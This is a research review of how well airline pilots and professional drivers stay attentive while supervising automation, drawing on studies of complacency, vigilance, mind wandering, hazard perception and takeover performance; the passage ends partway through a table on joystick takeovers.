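Airline pilots spend much of their working time supervising machines that do the flying. An automation failure is often a mismatch between what the machine is doing and what it should be doing, so a pilot has to keep both in mind to notice it, whereas a screener can see a knife in an X-ray image. The machine also handles almost every event by itself, and the pilot usually has other work to do meanwhile.

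Other tasks can keep pilots from noticing a problem. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were preoccupied with a landing gear light that hadn't come on, and didn't notice their aircraft slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) describes how airlines responded by dividing the work, so that one pilot flies and the other, the "pilot monitoring", mainly watches for anything wrong. Accidents involving lapses in monitoring continued after this change.

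### Complacency and the vigilance decrement

Automation complacency occurs when people monitor an automated system less well because it has been reliable and other tasks compete for their attention. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it need not get worse with time on task. A pilot who already trusts the autopilot may stop checking it as soon as she engages it, and her monitoring would then be equally poor throughout. A rest break should help with a vigilance decrement, but it wouldn't change how much she trusts the autopilot.

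Complacency is easy to mistake for a vigilance decrement because trust in a machine can grow during a watch. Someone who checks the machine less and less because it keeps working will detect fewer failures over time, even if she can still concentrate well. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the watch length the same and varying how the machine performs or how much else people have to do.

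### Automation that fails at a steady rate

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work at a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the automation's reliability stayed low or stayed high throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

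Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an earlier version with 24 adults. In each ten-minute period, 16 malfunctions each moved the pointer on one of four gauges away from the centre. The automation caught 14 at high reliability and nine at low reliability. When it caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

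In the 1993 experiment, people detected about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The difference became substantial after about 20 minutes.

Time on task alone can't explain this difference, because both groups had been watching for equally long. In the 1992 version, the variable-reliability group was detecting more than 80% of failures after the first 40 minutes, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the automation off. The constant-reliability group then detected more malfunctions, but still fewer than the other group.

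"Complacency" suggests too much faith in a good machine, which doesn't fit these results very well. In the 1992 version, people whose automation consistently missed seven of 16 malfunctions did no better at catching them than people whose automation consistently missed two, though a machine that misses seven hardly deserves trust. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a device early on if it behaves consistently, which could happen with a mediocre device as well as a good one. But there were only six people at each constant level, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference.

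The term is also a little unfair to the participants, because the experimenters told them to focus on tracking and fuel management, while also warning them that the automation was imperfect. Those with constant automation may have followed the first instruction more closely. However, those with variable automation monitored better and performed just as well at tracking and fuel management.

When the 1993 participants had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency seems to require competing work, at least in sessions this short. The controllers in the 1982 radar experiment had no competing work, which may be why those who believed a computer would correct the altitudes were not reliably slower than those who made the corrections themselves.

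Automation in a real cockpit fails much less often than twice in ten minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, in the first or last ten minutes. Only about half of the people who also had other tasks detected an early failure, and fewer detected a late one. Both complacency and the vigilance decrement may have contributed. The low early detection rate is what one would expect from competing work. The further drop is a decline with time on task, though growing trust in the automation could have caused some of it.

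### Are experts less complacent?

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency affects both naive and expert participants and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". This does not establish that experts are as complacent as everyone else.

In a 2001 experiment, Galster and Parasuraman found complacency among general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. That finding doesn't rule out an advantage over non-pilots, because complacent pilots could still catch, say, twice as many failures on the same tasks.

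The claim about practice has more direct support. In the 1992 experiment, people with constant automation worked at the simulation for well over an hour and a half before the automation shut down, and they still detected its failures poorly. But that is very little practice compared with a pilot's career, and supervising a machine that never changed might strengthen the habit of leaving it alone.

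In *Trust but Verify*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Bhana (2010) argues that experienced airline pilots have developed strategies against complacency. This is plausible, since pilots have a strong interest in catching failures and many opportunities to learn how. However, studies of pilots in simulators give reasons to doubt that these strategies work.

### What pilots look at

In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the best-known study of where airline pilots look. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator while the researchers tracked their eye movements. The scenario included several events that were difficult to manage with the automation.

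The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the indicators of what the automation was doing. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does, such as holding an altitude or descending to a new one. The pilots often failed to check that the automation had accepted a mode they had selected, or to notice when it changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the indicator but didn't work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft.

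Some of these were failures of attention and others of recognition, two of the three steps needed to prevent a crash. Gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation contributed. Better training could fill those gaps, but it would help less with a mode change that a pilot never looked at.

It is hard to say how much of this was complacency. Pilots may look less at the mode indicators because they trust the automation, because the indicators are small and dull, or because they can usually spot a problem from speed and altitude. The study also had no untrained comparison group, and people who can't fly a 747 would hardly know what to look for.

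### What pilots think about

In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 airline pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flight hours, fly a simulated arrival into New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight, or something unrelated to it. The pilots could choose between two levels of automation, and the higher one managed the descent largely by itself.

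| | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a required altitude or speed | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the requirements | 26% | 53% | 21% |

When pilots used more automation, they thought ahead more, as its designers had hoped, but did not daydream more. Their minds wandered when the flight was going well. They also wandered in 25% of reports when neither pilot was operating the automation's controls, compared with only 2% when one was.

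Casner and Schooler warn that if minds wander when things go well, more reliable automation could make its supervisors less attentive. But the pilots chose their own level of automation, so those who chose the lower level may have differed in other ways. Only 24 of the 144 reports came from that level. The results also concern what pilots were thinking about, which doesn't show whether they missed failures.

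### A quarter of altitude callouts missed

Casner and Schooler's 2015 study connected pilots' thoughts with their performance. Sixteen working 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, each acted as pilot monitoring on three simulated flight segments. They had to make a standard callout each of the three times per segment that the aircraft approached an assigned altitude. Airlines introduced these callouts to make monitoring more reliable.

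The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made every callout. They knew they were in a study and had an experimenter sitting behind them, so inattention could well be worse on an ordinary flight.

Casner and Schooler found no reliable decline from the first callout to the third, but this does not show that the pilots were immune to the vigilance decrement. Each segment lasted only 16.5 minutes on average. With about 47 callouts at each point, the margin of error on the change is roughly 17 percentage points, so a decline as large as that of the volunteers in Teichner's pooled studies could have gone undetected.

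Competing tasks had a much larger effect. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment as a callout came due. Most of these interruptions, such as answering air traffic control, are part of the job. But they also gave pilots breaks from continuous watching, which Casner and Schooler think may have prevented a vigilance decrement.

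This evidence concerns competing tasks, which are one factor in complacency, but not trust in automation. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, and a pilot who forgets a routine callout might still notice a dangerous descent.

Experience may even have allowed pilots' attention to lapse earlier. Their thoughts had wandered from the flight in 36% of reports, at least as often at the beginning of a segment as later. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how seldom anything happens, so they can start daydreaming immediately. The study can't confirm this explanation because it included no novices.

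The pilots had some control over when their thoughts wandered. They reported unrelated thoughts 43% of the time when no callout was coming up and 30% of the time when one was. But this control looks stronger in the article than it was. On the approach to the airport, 84% of unrelated thoughts came during breaks between callouts, but so did 81 of all 110 reports (74%, although the article gives 84%). Even if the pilots' thoughts had wandered at random, most of the unrelated ones would have come during breaks.

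The same pilots also flew other segments, so Casner and Schooler could compare flying with monitoring. At the highest level of automation, pilots in both roles mostly watched the system work. They reported unrelated thoughts in 21% of cases when officially flying and 41% when officially monitoring. If this difference is real, simply being responsible for the flight keeps people's minds on it.

The 41% figure is doubtful, though. It comes from 41 reports out of 101, but elsewhere the article gives 34 out of 102 for monitoring pilots under the highest automation. The two counts add up to the article's totals for the two arrivals the pilots monitored, one automated and one flown by hand, so 41 out of 101 may belong to the hand-flown arrival. The correct comparison would then be between 21% and 33%, and that gap could plausibly be due to chance. The 18 pilots in the 2014 study, who were all flying,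 reported unrelated thoughts 18% of the time, which gives the idea some further support.

### Can thousands of hours teach someone to notice a failure?

The pilots in the 2015 study also flew segments without their usual automation, and Casner and colleagues described the results in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and serious problems with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as tracking their position without a map, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered when they used automation.

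Pilots who daydream while the automation flies may lose practice at following the flight in their heads. Alternatively, pilots who find that mental work hard may be more inclined to leave it to the automation. Sixteen pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right. Many flight hours did not guarantee that a pilot would recognise a failed instrument.

The most direct test of whether flight hours matter comes from a US Army laboratory. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators on a modern version of the flight simulation that Parasuraman's team had used. The aviators averaged about 2,200 flight hours, with wide variation. They managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable.

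Neither flight hours nor age predicted how well the aviators scored. But with 17 people, only a strong correlation of about 0.5 or more would normally be statistically significant, so experience could still have had a moderate effect. The score also covered all four tasks, so it did not isolate the detection of automation failures. Each trial lasted about five minutes, far too short to test for a vigilance decrement.

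The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference, but there is little sign that they had learned from experience to adjust quickly to less reliable automation. Their ratings of how much they trusted automation also did not predict how much they used it. If that holds more generally, employers could not identify complacent monitors by asking how much they trust automation.

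Using automation did not make the work feel easier either. Ranes and colleagues suggest that this was because the aviators kept monitoring the automation rather than becoming complacent. But they did not measure monitoring directly in this analysis, and the effort of switching automation on and off may also have contributed.

These studies and the earlier experiments on complacency measured quite different things.

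| Study | Evidence on complacency | Evidence on time on task |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993 | Failures detected with constant and variable reliability | Tracked over 30-minute sessions, but mixed with changes in trust |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996 | A single failure, with and without competing tasks | Early failure compared with late failure |
| Sarter and colleagues, 2007 | Missed mode changes, without separating trust from other causes | None |
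| Casner and Schooler, 2014 | Thoughts at two levels of automation | None |
| Casner and Schooler, 2015 | Competing tasks, but not trust | Callouts over 16.5 minutes |
| Ranes and colleagues, 2025 | Trust and use of automation, but not missed failures | None |

Casner and Schooler did not test whether flight hours predicted missed callouts or wandering thoughts, so the Army experiment is the only one of these pilot studies that reports how flight hours relate to performance. It does not show whether experience slows a pilot's decline over a long watch.

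UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a news article about the 2015 study, nevertheless says that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers work, however carefully employers select or train them. The study tested neither selection nor training. Casner and Schooler themselves suggest, more hopefully, that people might be able to learn to keep their thoughts from wandering at bad moments.

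Flight hours, like years in other monitoring jobs, may be a poor measure of relevant experience because few include a serious automation failure. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey are generally pessimistic about the benefits of practice, but they make an exception for people who have experienced automation failures themselves. The number of failures a pilot has had to catch, most of them probably in a simulator, might therefore predict how well she monitors better than her total flight hours.

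## Do professional drivers stay attentive longer than other drivers?

No published study seems to have compared how quickly professional and ordinary drivers lose attention while supervising an automated vehicle. The closest studies test only ordinary drivers, compare professionals with other drivers during manual driving, or follow professionals without a comparison group. If professional experience does help, it should show in long-haul truck drivers, who may have spent 20,000 hours looking at the road.

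### Forty minutes in a simulated automated car

Ordinary drivers quickly get worse at watching for hazards in an automated vehicle. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), 22 young adults who were not professional drivers watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and tended to react more slowly as the drive went on. If the 30% is relative to the starting rate, someone who at first caught nine hazards in ten would end up catching about six, a much larger fall than the ten-point average in Teichner's pooled laboratory studies.

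The participants also found watching for hazards in a self-driving car demanding and distressing, as Grier's students had found their factory inspection task.

The same researchers then tested 60 licensed drivers. Rice University's *Warning: automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. In the first ten minutes, it was about 88% at best. A test driver who missed one hazard in eight would be a poor safeguard even if her accuracy never declined. The radio station KTTZ describes the participants as Texas Tech students, so this experiment isn't evidence about professionals either.

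A stricter criterion probably doesn't explain the decline. *The Effect of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Truck Drivers' Defensive Driving* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Greenlee's group compared assisted with manual driving. As the drive went on, assisted drivers became less sensitive to hazards and more prone to false alarms than manual drivers. A stricter criterion would produce fewer false alarms, as happened with baggage screeners and mammogram readers as their sessions continued. The assisted drivers seem instead to have become worse at judging the road ahead, or to have looked away and then guessed.

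### Supervising drivers who crashed anyway

Some drivers supervising automation in a real car also fail to respond in time. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, ran a test-track experiment with a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a person imitates the automation. The car followed another vehicle, which suddenly swerved to avoid a garbage bag in the lane. The system gave no warning, so the driver had to notice the bag and act. One third of the drivers responded late or not at all and hit the bag. Those who had to keep their hands on the wheel hit it as often as those who didn't.

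The car had driven very reliably until then, which may have been part of the problem. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that no drivers crashed when an automated system asked them to take over before the same event.

Pipkorn suggests that some drivers may have crashed because they didn't understand that they needed to respond, rather than because their attention lapsed. They could have been looking straight at the bag while they waited for the car to deal with it, in which case staying alert for longer would not have prevented the crash. The crashes also don't show how quickly attention declines, because the experiment didn't compare an early bag with a late one.

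Professional test drivers know that the vehicle is under test, so they should be less likely to assume that it will handle every situation. But anyone could learn this from a briefing, including someone who has never driven for a living.

### Young truck drivers at night

Most research comparing professional drivers with other people concerns sleepiness, which is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement. Sleepiness also differs from boredom, the unpleasant feeling of having too little to engage with, and from mind wandering, which is thinking about something other than the task. A driver can be bored while wide awake, or daydream without being bored. Any of the three might contribute to the decrement, but none is a measure of it. *Boring and Demanding*, a study of partly automated driving, describes monitoring as both monotonous and challenging, so a driver who gets used to the monotony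 may still find monitoring hard.

Anna Anund and her colleagues in Sweden compared 11 professional drivers with 15 other drivers in *Are professional drivers less sleepy than non-professional drivers?* (2017). A conference version by Anund, Fors and Ahlström, *Sleepiness and the effect on driving*, gives more detail. All the participants were men aged 18 to 25, and the professionals drove heavy vehicles for a living. Each man steered a simulated vehicle, without automation, along a rural road for half an hour at a time, on different days and nights. Every five minutes he rated his sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and struggling to stay awake).

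The professionals reported less sleepiness than the other drivers, both by day and by night. But at night they blinked for longer, which is a sign of sleepiness, and crossed the lane markings more often. Even when drivers in both groups rated their sleepiness at 8 or 9 at night, the professionals crossed the markings more often and slowed down less.

Speed may explain some of the line crossings. The journal article reports that the professionals drove faster and suggests they might have done so unconsciously to fight off sleepiness. But the conference version reports no overall difference in speed.

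Anund and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to believe professional drivers learn to stay awake better than less experienced drivers. That seems fair for drivers this young. Survivor bias should also be smaller than among the lifeguards with 15 years' experience, because men under 26 have had little time to find out that they can't stand the job and quit. But the professionals could have had at most a few years of practice, and Anund and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to more experienced drivers.

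The night-time difference may also be less certain than its very small p-value implies. The analysis divided each drive into five-minute blocks and seems to have allowed for some drivers being worse than others on average, but not for the night affecting some drivers unusually badly. If so, two or three very sleepy professionals out of 11 could have produced much of the result.

None of this shows who declined faster. The analysis included time since the start of the drive, but the group differences in the conference version concern overall levels, day versus night driving, and drivers who were equally sleepy. Night driving also has its own effects. In a study by Sandberg, Anund and colleagues, it was associated with high sleepiness, lower speeds and a shift towards the left of the lane. A professional who drives badly at night may therefore be sleepy rather than unable to stay attentive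 for long.

A test driver could be as sleepy as Anund's professional drivers without the car leaving its lane, because it steers itself. Lane crossings would therefore not help detect her sleepiness, and if she also underestimated it, she and her employer would have little warning.

### Are long hours evidence of attention?

Professional drivers regularly work hours that would exhaust most people. The Swedish results suggest that at least part of this tolerance is habituation. Drivers who are often sleepy at the wheel may come to regard the feeling as normal and stop reporting it, although it still affects their driving. They might also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they are struggling to do their job.

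Lower ratings of fatigue and sleepiness may not be typical of all professional drivers. *Psychophysiology of Monotonous Driving, Fatigue and Sleepiness in Train and Non-Professional Drivers* compared 63 train drivers with 30 non-professional drivers. The train drivers drove far more hours a week, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

*An on-road study of sleepiness in split shifts among city bus drivers* (Anund, Fors and colleagues, 2018) tested 18 drivers whose working day had a long gap in the middle. Twelve said they had to fight to stay awake at the wheel at least two to four times a month, and one fell asleep while driving during the study. On a separate reaction test, the drivers took 0.347 seconds to respond when working a split shift, compared with 0.337 on an ordinary afternoon shift. That difference hardly matters in traffic, but an average reaction time can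 hide rare and very serious lapses, such as falling asleep.

These drivers tolerate the hours in the sense that they keep doing the job. To show that they also stay attentive, researchers would have to measure whether the drivers still notice things late in a shift. How the drivers feel is a poor substitute and can mislead in either direction. For instance, the air traffic controllers Drogoul studied felt much sleepier at night, but their reactions were not reliably slower on average.

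### Skilled drivers using automation

If skill slowed the loss of attention, professional drivers would probably benefit, although skill is not the same as occupation. In a simulator study published in 2007, Young and Stanton tested drivers at four levels of skill with four levels of automation. *What's skill got to do with it?*, a later book chapter on the work, reports that skill had little effect on how mentally demanding drivers said the task was. But on a second task, which measured drivers' spare mental capacity, the effect of automation depended on their skill.

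According to the same chapter, some levels of automation reduce experienced drivers' attention as well as their workload. A skilled driver who saves effort on steering may therefore pay less attention overall instead of watching the road more closely. But the study compared levels of automation rather than the beginning and end of a long watch, so it doesn't show whether skilled drivers' attention lasts longer.

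Better evidence suggests that experience raises the starting level of attention. Huang and colleagues describe a 2021 simulator study by He and others, in which drivers supervised a car that controlled its own speed and steering. Experienced drivers acted in anticipation of developing traffic conflicts more often than novices did, so they must have been looking ahead and understanding what they saw. Drivers with a second task anticipated less, so distraction can apparently reduce the benefit of experience.

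### Three truck drivers and 120 hours of road

The study closest to a test driver's work took place on a Chinese express company's delivery route. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Fatigue Levels*, followed three professional truck drivers between Suzhou and Xiaogan, a journey of 802 kilometres that took nearly 11 hours. Each man drove manually on two days and with assistance on two others. The system kept the truck in its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver still had to supervise it. On the assisted days, it was active for about 97% of the motorway driving.

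Every two hours, an experimenter played a loud beep twice and timed how long the driver took to press a button. The drivers also rated their sleepiness every hour.

| | Manual driving | Assisted driving |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the beep | Slowed by 0.032 seconds every two hours | No reliable change |
| Sleepiness rating | Rose by about 0.29 points an hour | Rose at a similar rate, but about one point lower on average |

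In manual driving, the drivers' responses slowed by about an eighth of a second between the first test and the last, eight hours later. The difference between this trend and the trend with assistance was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The drivers also blinked less often and more briefly with assistance.

Experiments on car drivers usually find the opposite. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, for example, tested 59 people in drives of about 48 minutes and found that supervising brought out sleepiness that manual driving had concealed. In another experiment, which Huang and colleagues cite, drivers' faces showed clear signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes of assisted driving, compared with about 40 minutes of manual driving.

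*The Influence of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Fatigue Development* (2024), an English summary of the truck study, offers two explanations. Professional drivers may feel more responsible and therefore keep looking for hazards even when the system is driving. Alternatively, the difference may come from the setting, since most of the car studies used simulators, where a crash has no real consequences. The truck study cannot show which explanation is right because it did not test ordinary drivers.

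The result also has limited relevance to vigilance. Anyone who is awake will notice a 95-decibel beep, but a driver has to be watching the road to notice a stopped car. The beep test therefore measures general alertness and how quickly a driver can reach a button. Huang and colleagues point out that assistance makes the button easier to reach because it frees the driver's hands. This could explain why responses were faster overall, but it less easily explains why the gap grew during the day.

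The study also had only three drivers and 30 rounds of beeps in each condition. The researchers chose men who had already used the system for more than two years, and people who disliked supervising it would probably have stopped using it sooner. The drivers could smoke, play music and stop at service areas, so the results apply to a normal working day with breaks. Three of the six authors worked for the company that makes the system, so an independent replication would be welcome.

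Even on the assisted days, the drivers' sleepiness ratings rose by 0.29 points an hour, which would amount to about 2.6 points on the nine-point scale between the first and last of the day's ten ratings.

The 2025 article on the same three drivers comes closer to measuring attention to the road. Huang and colleagues examined 868 times the truck approached a slip road where other vehicles could join the motorway. They recorded whether the driver changed lane, sped up, slowed down or at least got ready to act. The drivers took defensive action more often and sooner with assistance than without it.

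This is encouraging, since a driver who prepares for a merging car must have noticed the slip road. But drivers might act more often with assistance on for reasons other than better attention. Assistance systems are not very good at anticipating merging traffic, so a driver who knows this has more reason to step in. Some preparations may also be easier to see with assistance on. For example, the researchers counted moving a foot to the accelerator as getting ready, but a manual driver usually has his foot there already. Slip roads are also regular and visible, so watching for one is easier than watching for a failure that could happen anywhere.

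Similar studies of bus, taxi or ride-hailing drivers supervising automation seem to be missing altogether.

### Does familiarity lead to more checking or less?

Those truck drivers knew their system well, which could have made them more or less attentive. A driver who has seen it mishandle merging cars will probably watch slip roads more closely. But after months without a problem on the open motorway, he may hardly check the system there. The complacency experiments described earlier give some reason to expect less checking, because people whose automation performed consistently caught fewer of its failures.

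Studies of long-term use don't settle the question. Huang and colleagues cite a six-month study in which 79 drivers used a system that adapted the car's speed to the limit. The drivers became more inclined to override it as they gained experience with it, but they may simply have wanted to drive faster. *Driving without awareness* reports a study in which paid participants drove the same simulated road regularly over 12 weeks, to examine how driving becomes so routine that people do it without conscious attention. But they drove manually, which is different from practising supervision of an automated system.

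Nobody seems to have done an equivalent study with an automated vehicle, tracking how often the same drivers check the road and the system over their first fifty weeks. How often they check might not be the right measure, because a driver who learns where the system usually fails could check it less often and still catch more of its usual failures, while becoming more likely to miss a new one.

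## Do experienced drivers respond better once a hazard appears?

A driver who is watching the road still has to recognise a hazard and respond to it well. Years of driving should help most with these steps, because drivers practise them every day. Researchers measure recognition with short films of traffic, and responses with takeover experiments, in which a person resumes control of an automated vehicle.

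### Recognising hazards on film

Many licensing authorities now give learners a hazard perception test. Learners usually watch clips filmed from the driver's seat and press a button as soon as they see a hazard developing. Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, describe hazard perception as detecting a hazard, judging how serious it is and choosing a response.

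A press normally counts only if it falls within a scoring window. In a test for taxi drivers described in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, the window opened when the hazard began to emerge and closed when braking or swerving could no longer prevent a collision. Each clip lasted 8 to 15 seconds and contained one hazard.

New drivers typically do worse than experienced ones on hazard perception tests, according to *Road user hazard perception tests*, a review of 49 studies, although the studies varied a great deal. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, both groups took the test inside a brain scanner. New drivers took 3.58 seconds on average to respond, compared with 1.32 seconds for experienced drivers. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 63 metres in the extra 2.26 seconds.

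Experience seems to improve drivers' judgement of what they are looking at more than it speeds up their looking, which may explain most of this advantage. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* cites many studies in which new drivers looked at the hazard about as early as experienced drivers did but took longer to press the button. How dangerous people thought a hazard was also affected how quickly they responded.

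But a quick press doesn't always indicate good judgement, because someone with a looser criterion for responding will also press early. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that a person's sensitivity to risk can influence the results, and that a button press doesn't show what the person was responding to.

Hazard prediction tests avoid this problem by stopping the clip before the hazard has fully developed and having drivers predict what happens next. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021, *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*) designed a 36-clip test and gave it to 54 new and 47 experienced drivers. They chose this format because reaction-time tests may fail to separate new from experienced drivers in developing countries, where drivers meet more hazards. Prediction may also be the better measure for professionals. When researchers gave both kinds of test to fire-engine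 drivers, only the prediction test distinguished experienced drivers with a low crash risk from those with a high risk.

Experience matters most when the hazard is hidden. New drivers do about as well as experienced ones when they can see a pedestrian on the pavement who then steps into the road. They do worse when something unrelated to the hazard, such as a parked van, blocks their view of it. In *Exploring the effects of driving experience on hazard awareness and risk perception* (2013), young, inexperienced drivers, experienced drivers and taxi drivers watched ten short films of real traffic. The taxi drivers were the most sensitive to hidden hazards and the young drivers the least.

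This is some of the better evidence that driving for a living gives drivers an advantage beyond ordinary driving experience, though survivor bias could explain part of it. *Expert Drivers and Situational Awareness* (2017) reports a similar advantage among paramedics. They were better than other drivers at understanding a traffic scene and predicting what would happen next, while the other drivers were better at reporting surface details, such as the presence of a blue car. The comparison controlled for age, memory and driving experience, so the paramedics' advantage probably came from something more specific than years of driving.

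Raftery and Wundersitz report that drivers who pass the hazard perception test at the first attempt have a lower crash risk than those who need at least three. Training can improve scores, with moderate to large effects in a meta-analysis by Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024), *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*. But there is much less evidence that it reduces crashes, and Raftery and Wundersitz warn that it might help people pass the test without making them safer.

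These tests show how well people recognise hazards when they are already looking for them. A ten-second clip gives attention little time to fade, and participants know that a hazard is probably coming. Experienced drivers' advantage may also depend on having attention to spare, since McKenna and Farrand found that a second task impaired hazard perception more in experienced drivers than in novices.

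### Regaining awareness after automated driving

A driver who has been looking away from the road needs time to regain situation awareness, the psychological term for knowing what is happening around them. This takes longer than getting their hands back on the steering wheel. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then tried to reproduce the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this, and at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds.

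Samuel and Fisher found that drivers who had been using automation needed at least eight seconds' warning to anticipate hazards as well as people who had been driving manually. But Wright and colleagues point out in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness* (2016) that those drivers were only 18 to 22 years old, so more experienced drivers might need less time.

Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, tested middle-aged drivers in a simulator. Some drove manually throughout. Others used automation and received an alert 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a latent hazard, a place where danger could emerge but had not yet. The middle-aged drivers anticipated a larger share of the hazards overall than the younger drivers had, and needed less warning to match people driving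 manually.

This result is more relevant to test driving than a simple reaction time would be, because the alert didn't reveal where the hazard was and the drivers still had to find it. But the alert did prompt them to look at the road, so the experiment can't show whether experienced drivers would have been looking without it.

The two groups differed in age as well as experience, and the younger drivers' results seem to come from the earlier experiment. Age may not matter much for how quickly drivers take over. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which age had no consistent effect on response times. But anticipating a hazard is a different skill from responding quickly, and a 20-year-old may be worse at it for reasons other than lack of practice, such as a greater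 tolerance for risk.

### Steadier steering and faster takeovers

Most takeover experiments simulate Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may do something else until the system asks her to take over. A fallback test driver, however, has to watch all the time and may have to intervene without being asked.

*Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 new drivers with 25 experienced ones in a simulated Level 3 car. Each driver faced two conflicts with other traffic, and the road carried either 10 or 30 vehicles per kilometre. The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and swerved less sharply, as measured by sideways acceleration.

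Drivers took control sooner on the busier road, contrary to earlier findings. The traffic may have kept them more alert, though Dai and colleagues suggest that differences between driving cultures may explain the conflict with earlier work. In their summary, they credit experience with steadier control but not with faster takeovers, and they mention no interaction between experience and traffic density.

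How quickly drivers respond and how well they control the car may depend on different factors. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 57 drivers take over nine times each in a simulator, with seven seconds' warning of a crash scene ahead. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster. How well they took over depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can manage and what the task demands. An experienced driver who finds an emergency lane change fairly easy would have more spare capacity, which could explain why Dai's experienced drivers steered better without a clear advantage in speed. However, Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they used years and distance driven only as part of a baseline for their statistical models.

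Professional truck drivers seem to take over quickly. In 2019, Lotz and colleagues reported on 755 time-critical takeovers in Level 3 trucks and estimated that 99.7% of reaction times were below 2.82 seconds. One published average for drivers in general is 2.96 seconds, with a standard deviation of nearly two seconds. If the two figures measured the same thing, almost all of the truck drivers' reaction times would have been faster than the general average.

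Experienced drivers probably didn't respond better once a hazard appeared. Reaction times vary with the warning, the vehicle and what the driver was doing beforehand, and researchers differ on when a takeover is complete. The meta-analysis of 129 studies found that people respond faster when the situation is more urgent, so urgency rather than experience could explain much of the truck drivers' quick responses. Separating the two explanations would require ordinary drivers to take over the same trucks in the same situations.

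### Taking over with a joystick

Driving experience can also make responses worse. He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of conventional driving habits on takeover performance in joystick-controlled autonomous vehicles*, tested 89 people on a university campus in a small automated van that had no steering wheel or pedals and travelled at less than 10 kilometres an hour. Twenty-eight had no driving licence, 33 had held one for less than three months, and 28 had held one for over two years and driven more than 10,000 kilometres. None had used an automated vehicle before, and all practised with the joystick first.

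In one task, the participant had to take over on an experimenter's command, brake to a stop, shift into drive, move the van forward and return control to the automation. In the other, the van approached a metre-high plastic barrier, and the participant had to take over and stop without being told to.

| Average | No licence | New licence | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the command | 1.53 seconds | 1.60 seconds | 2.23 seconds |
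| Whole commanded takeover | 8.44 seconds | 12.22 seconds | 11.09 seconds |
| Distance from the barrier after stopping | 3.90 metres | 4.24 metres | 5.32 metres |

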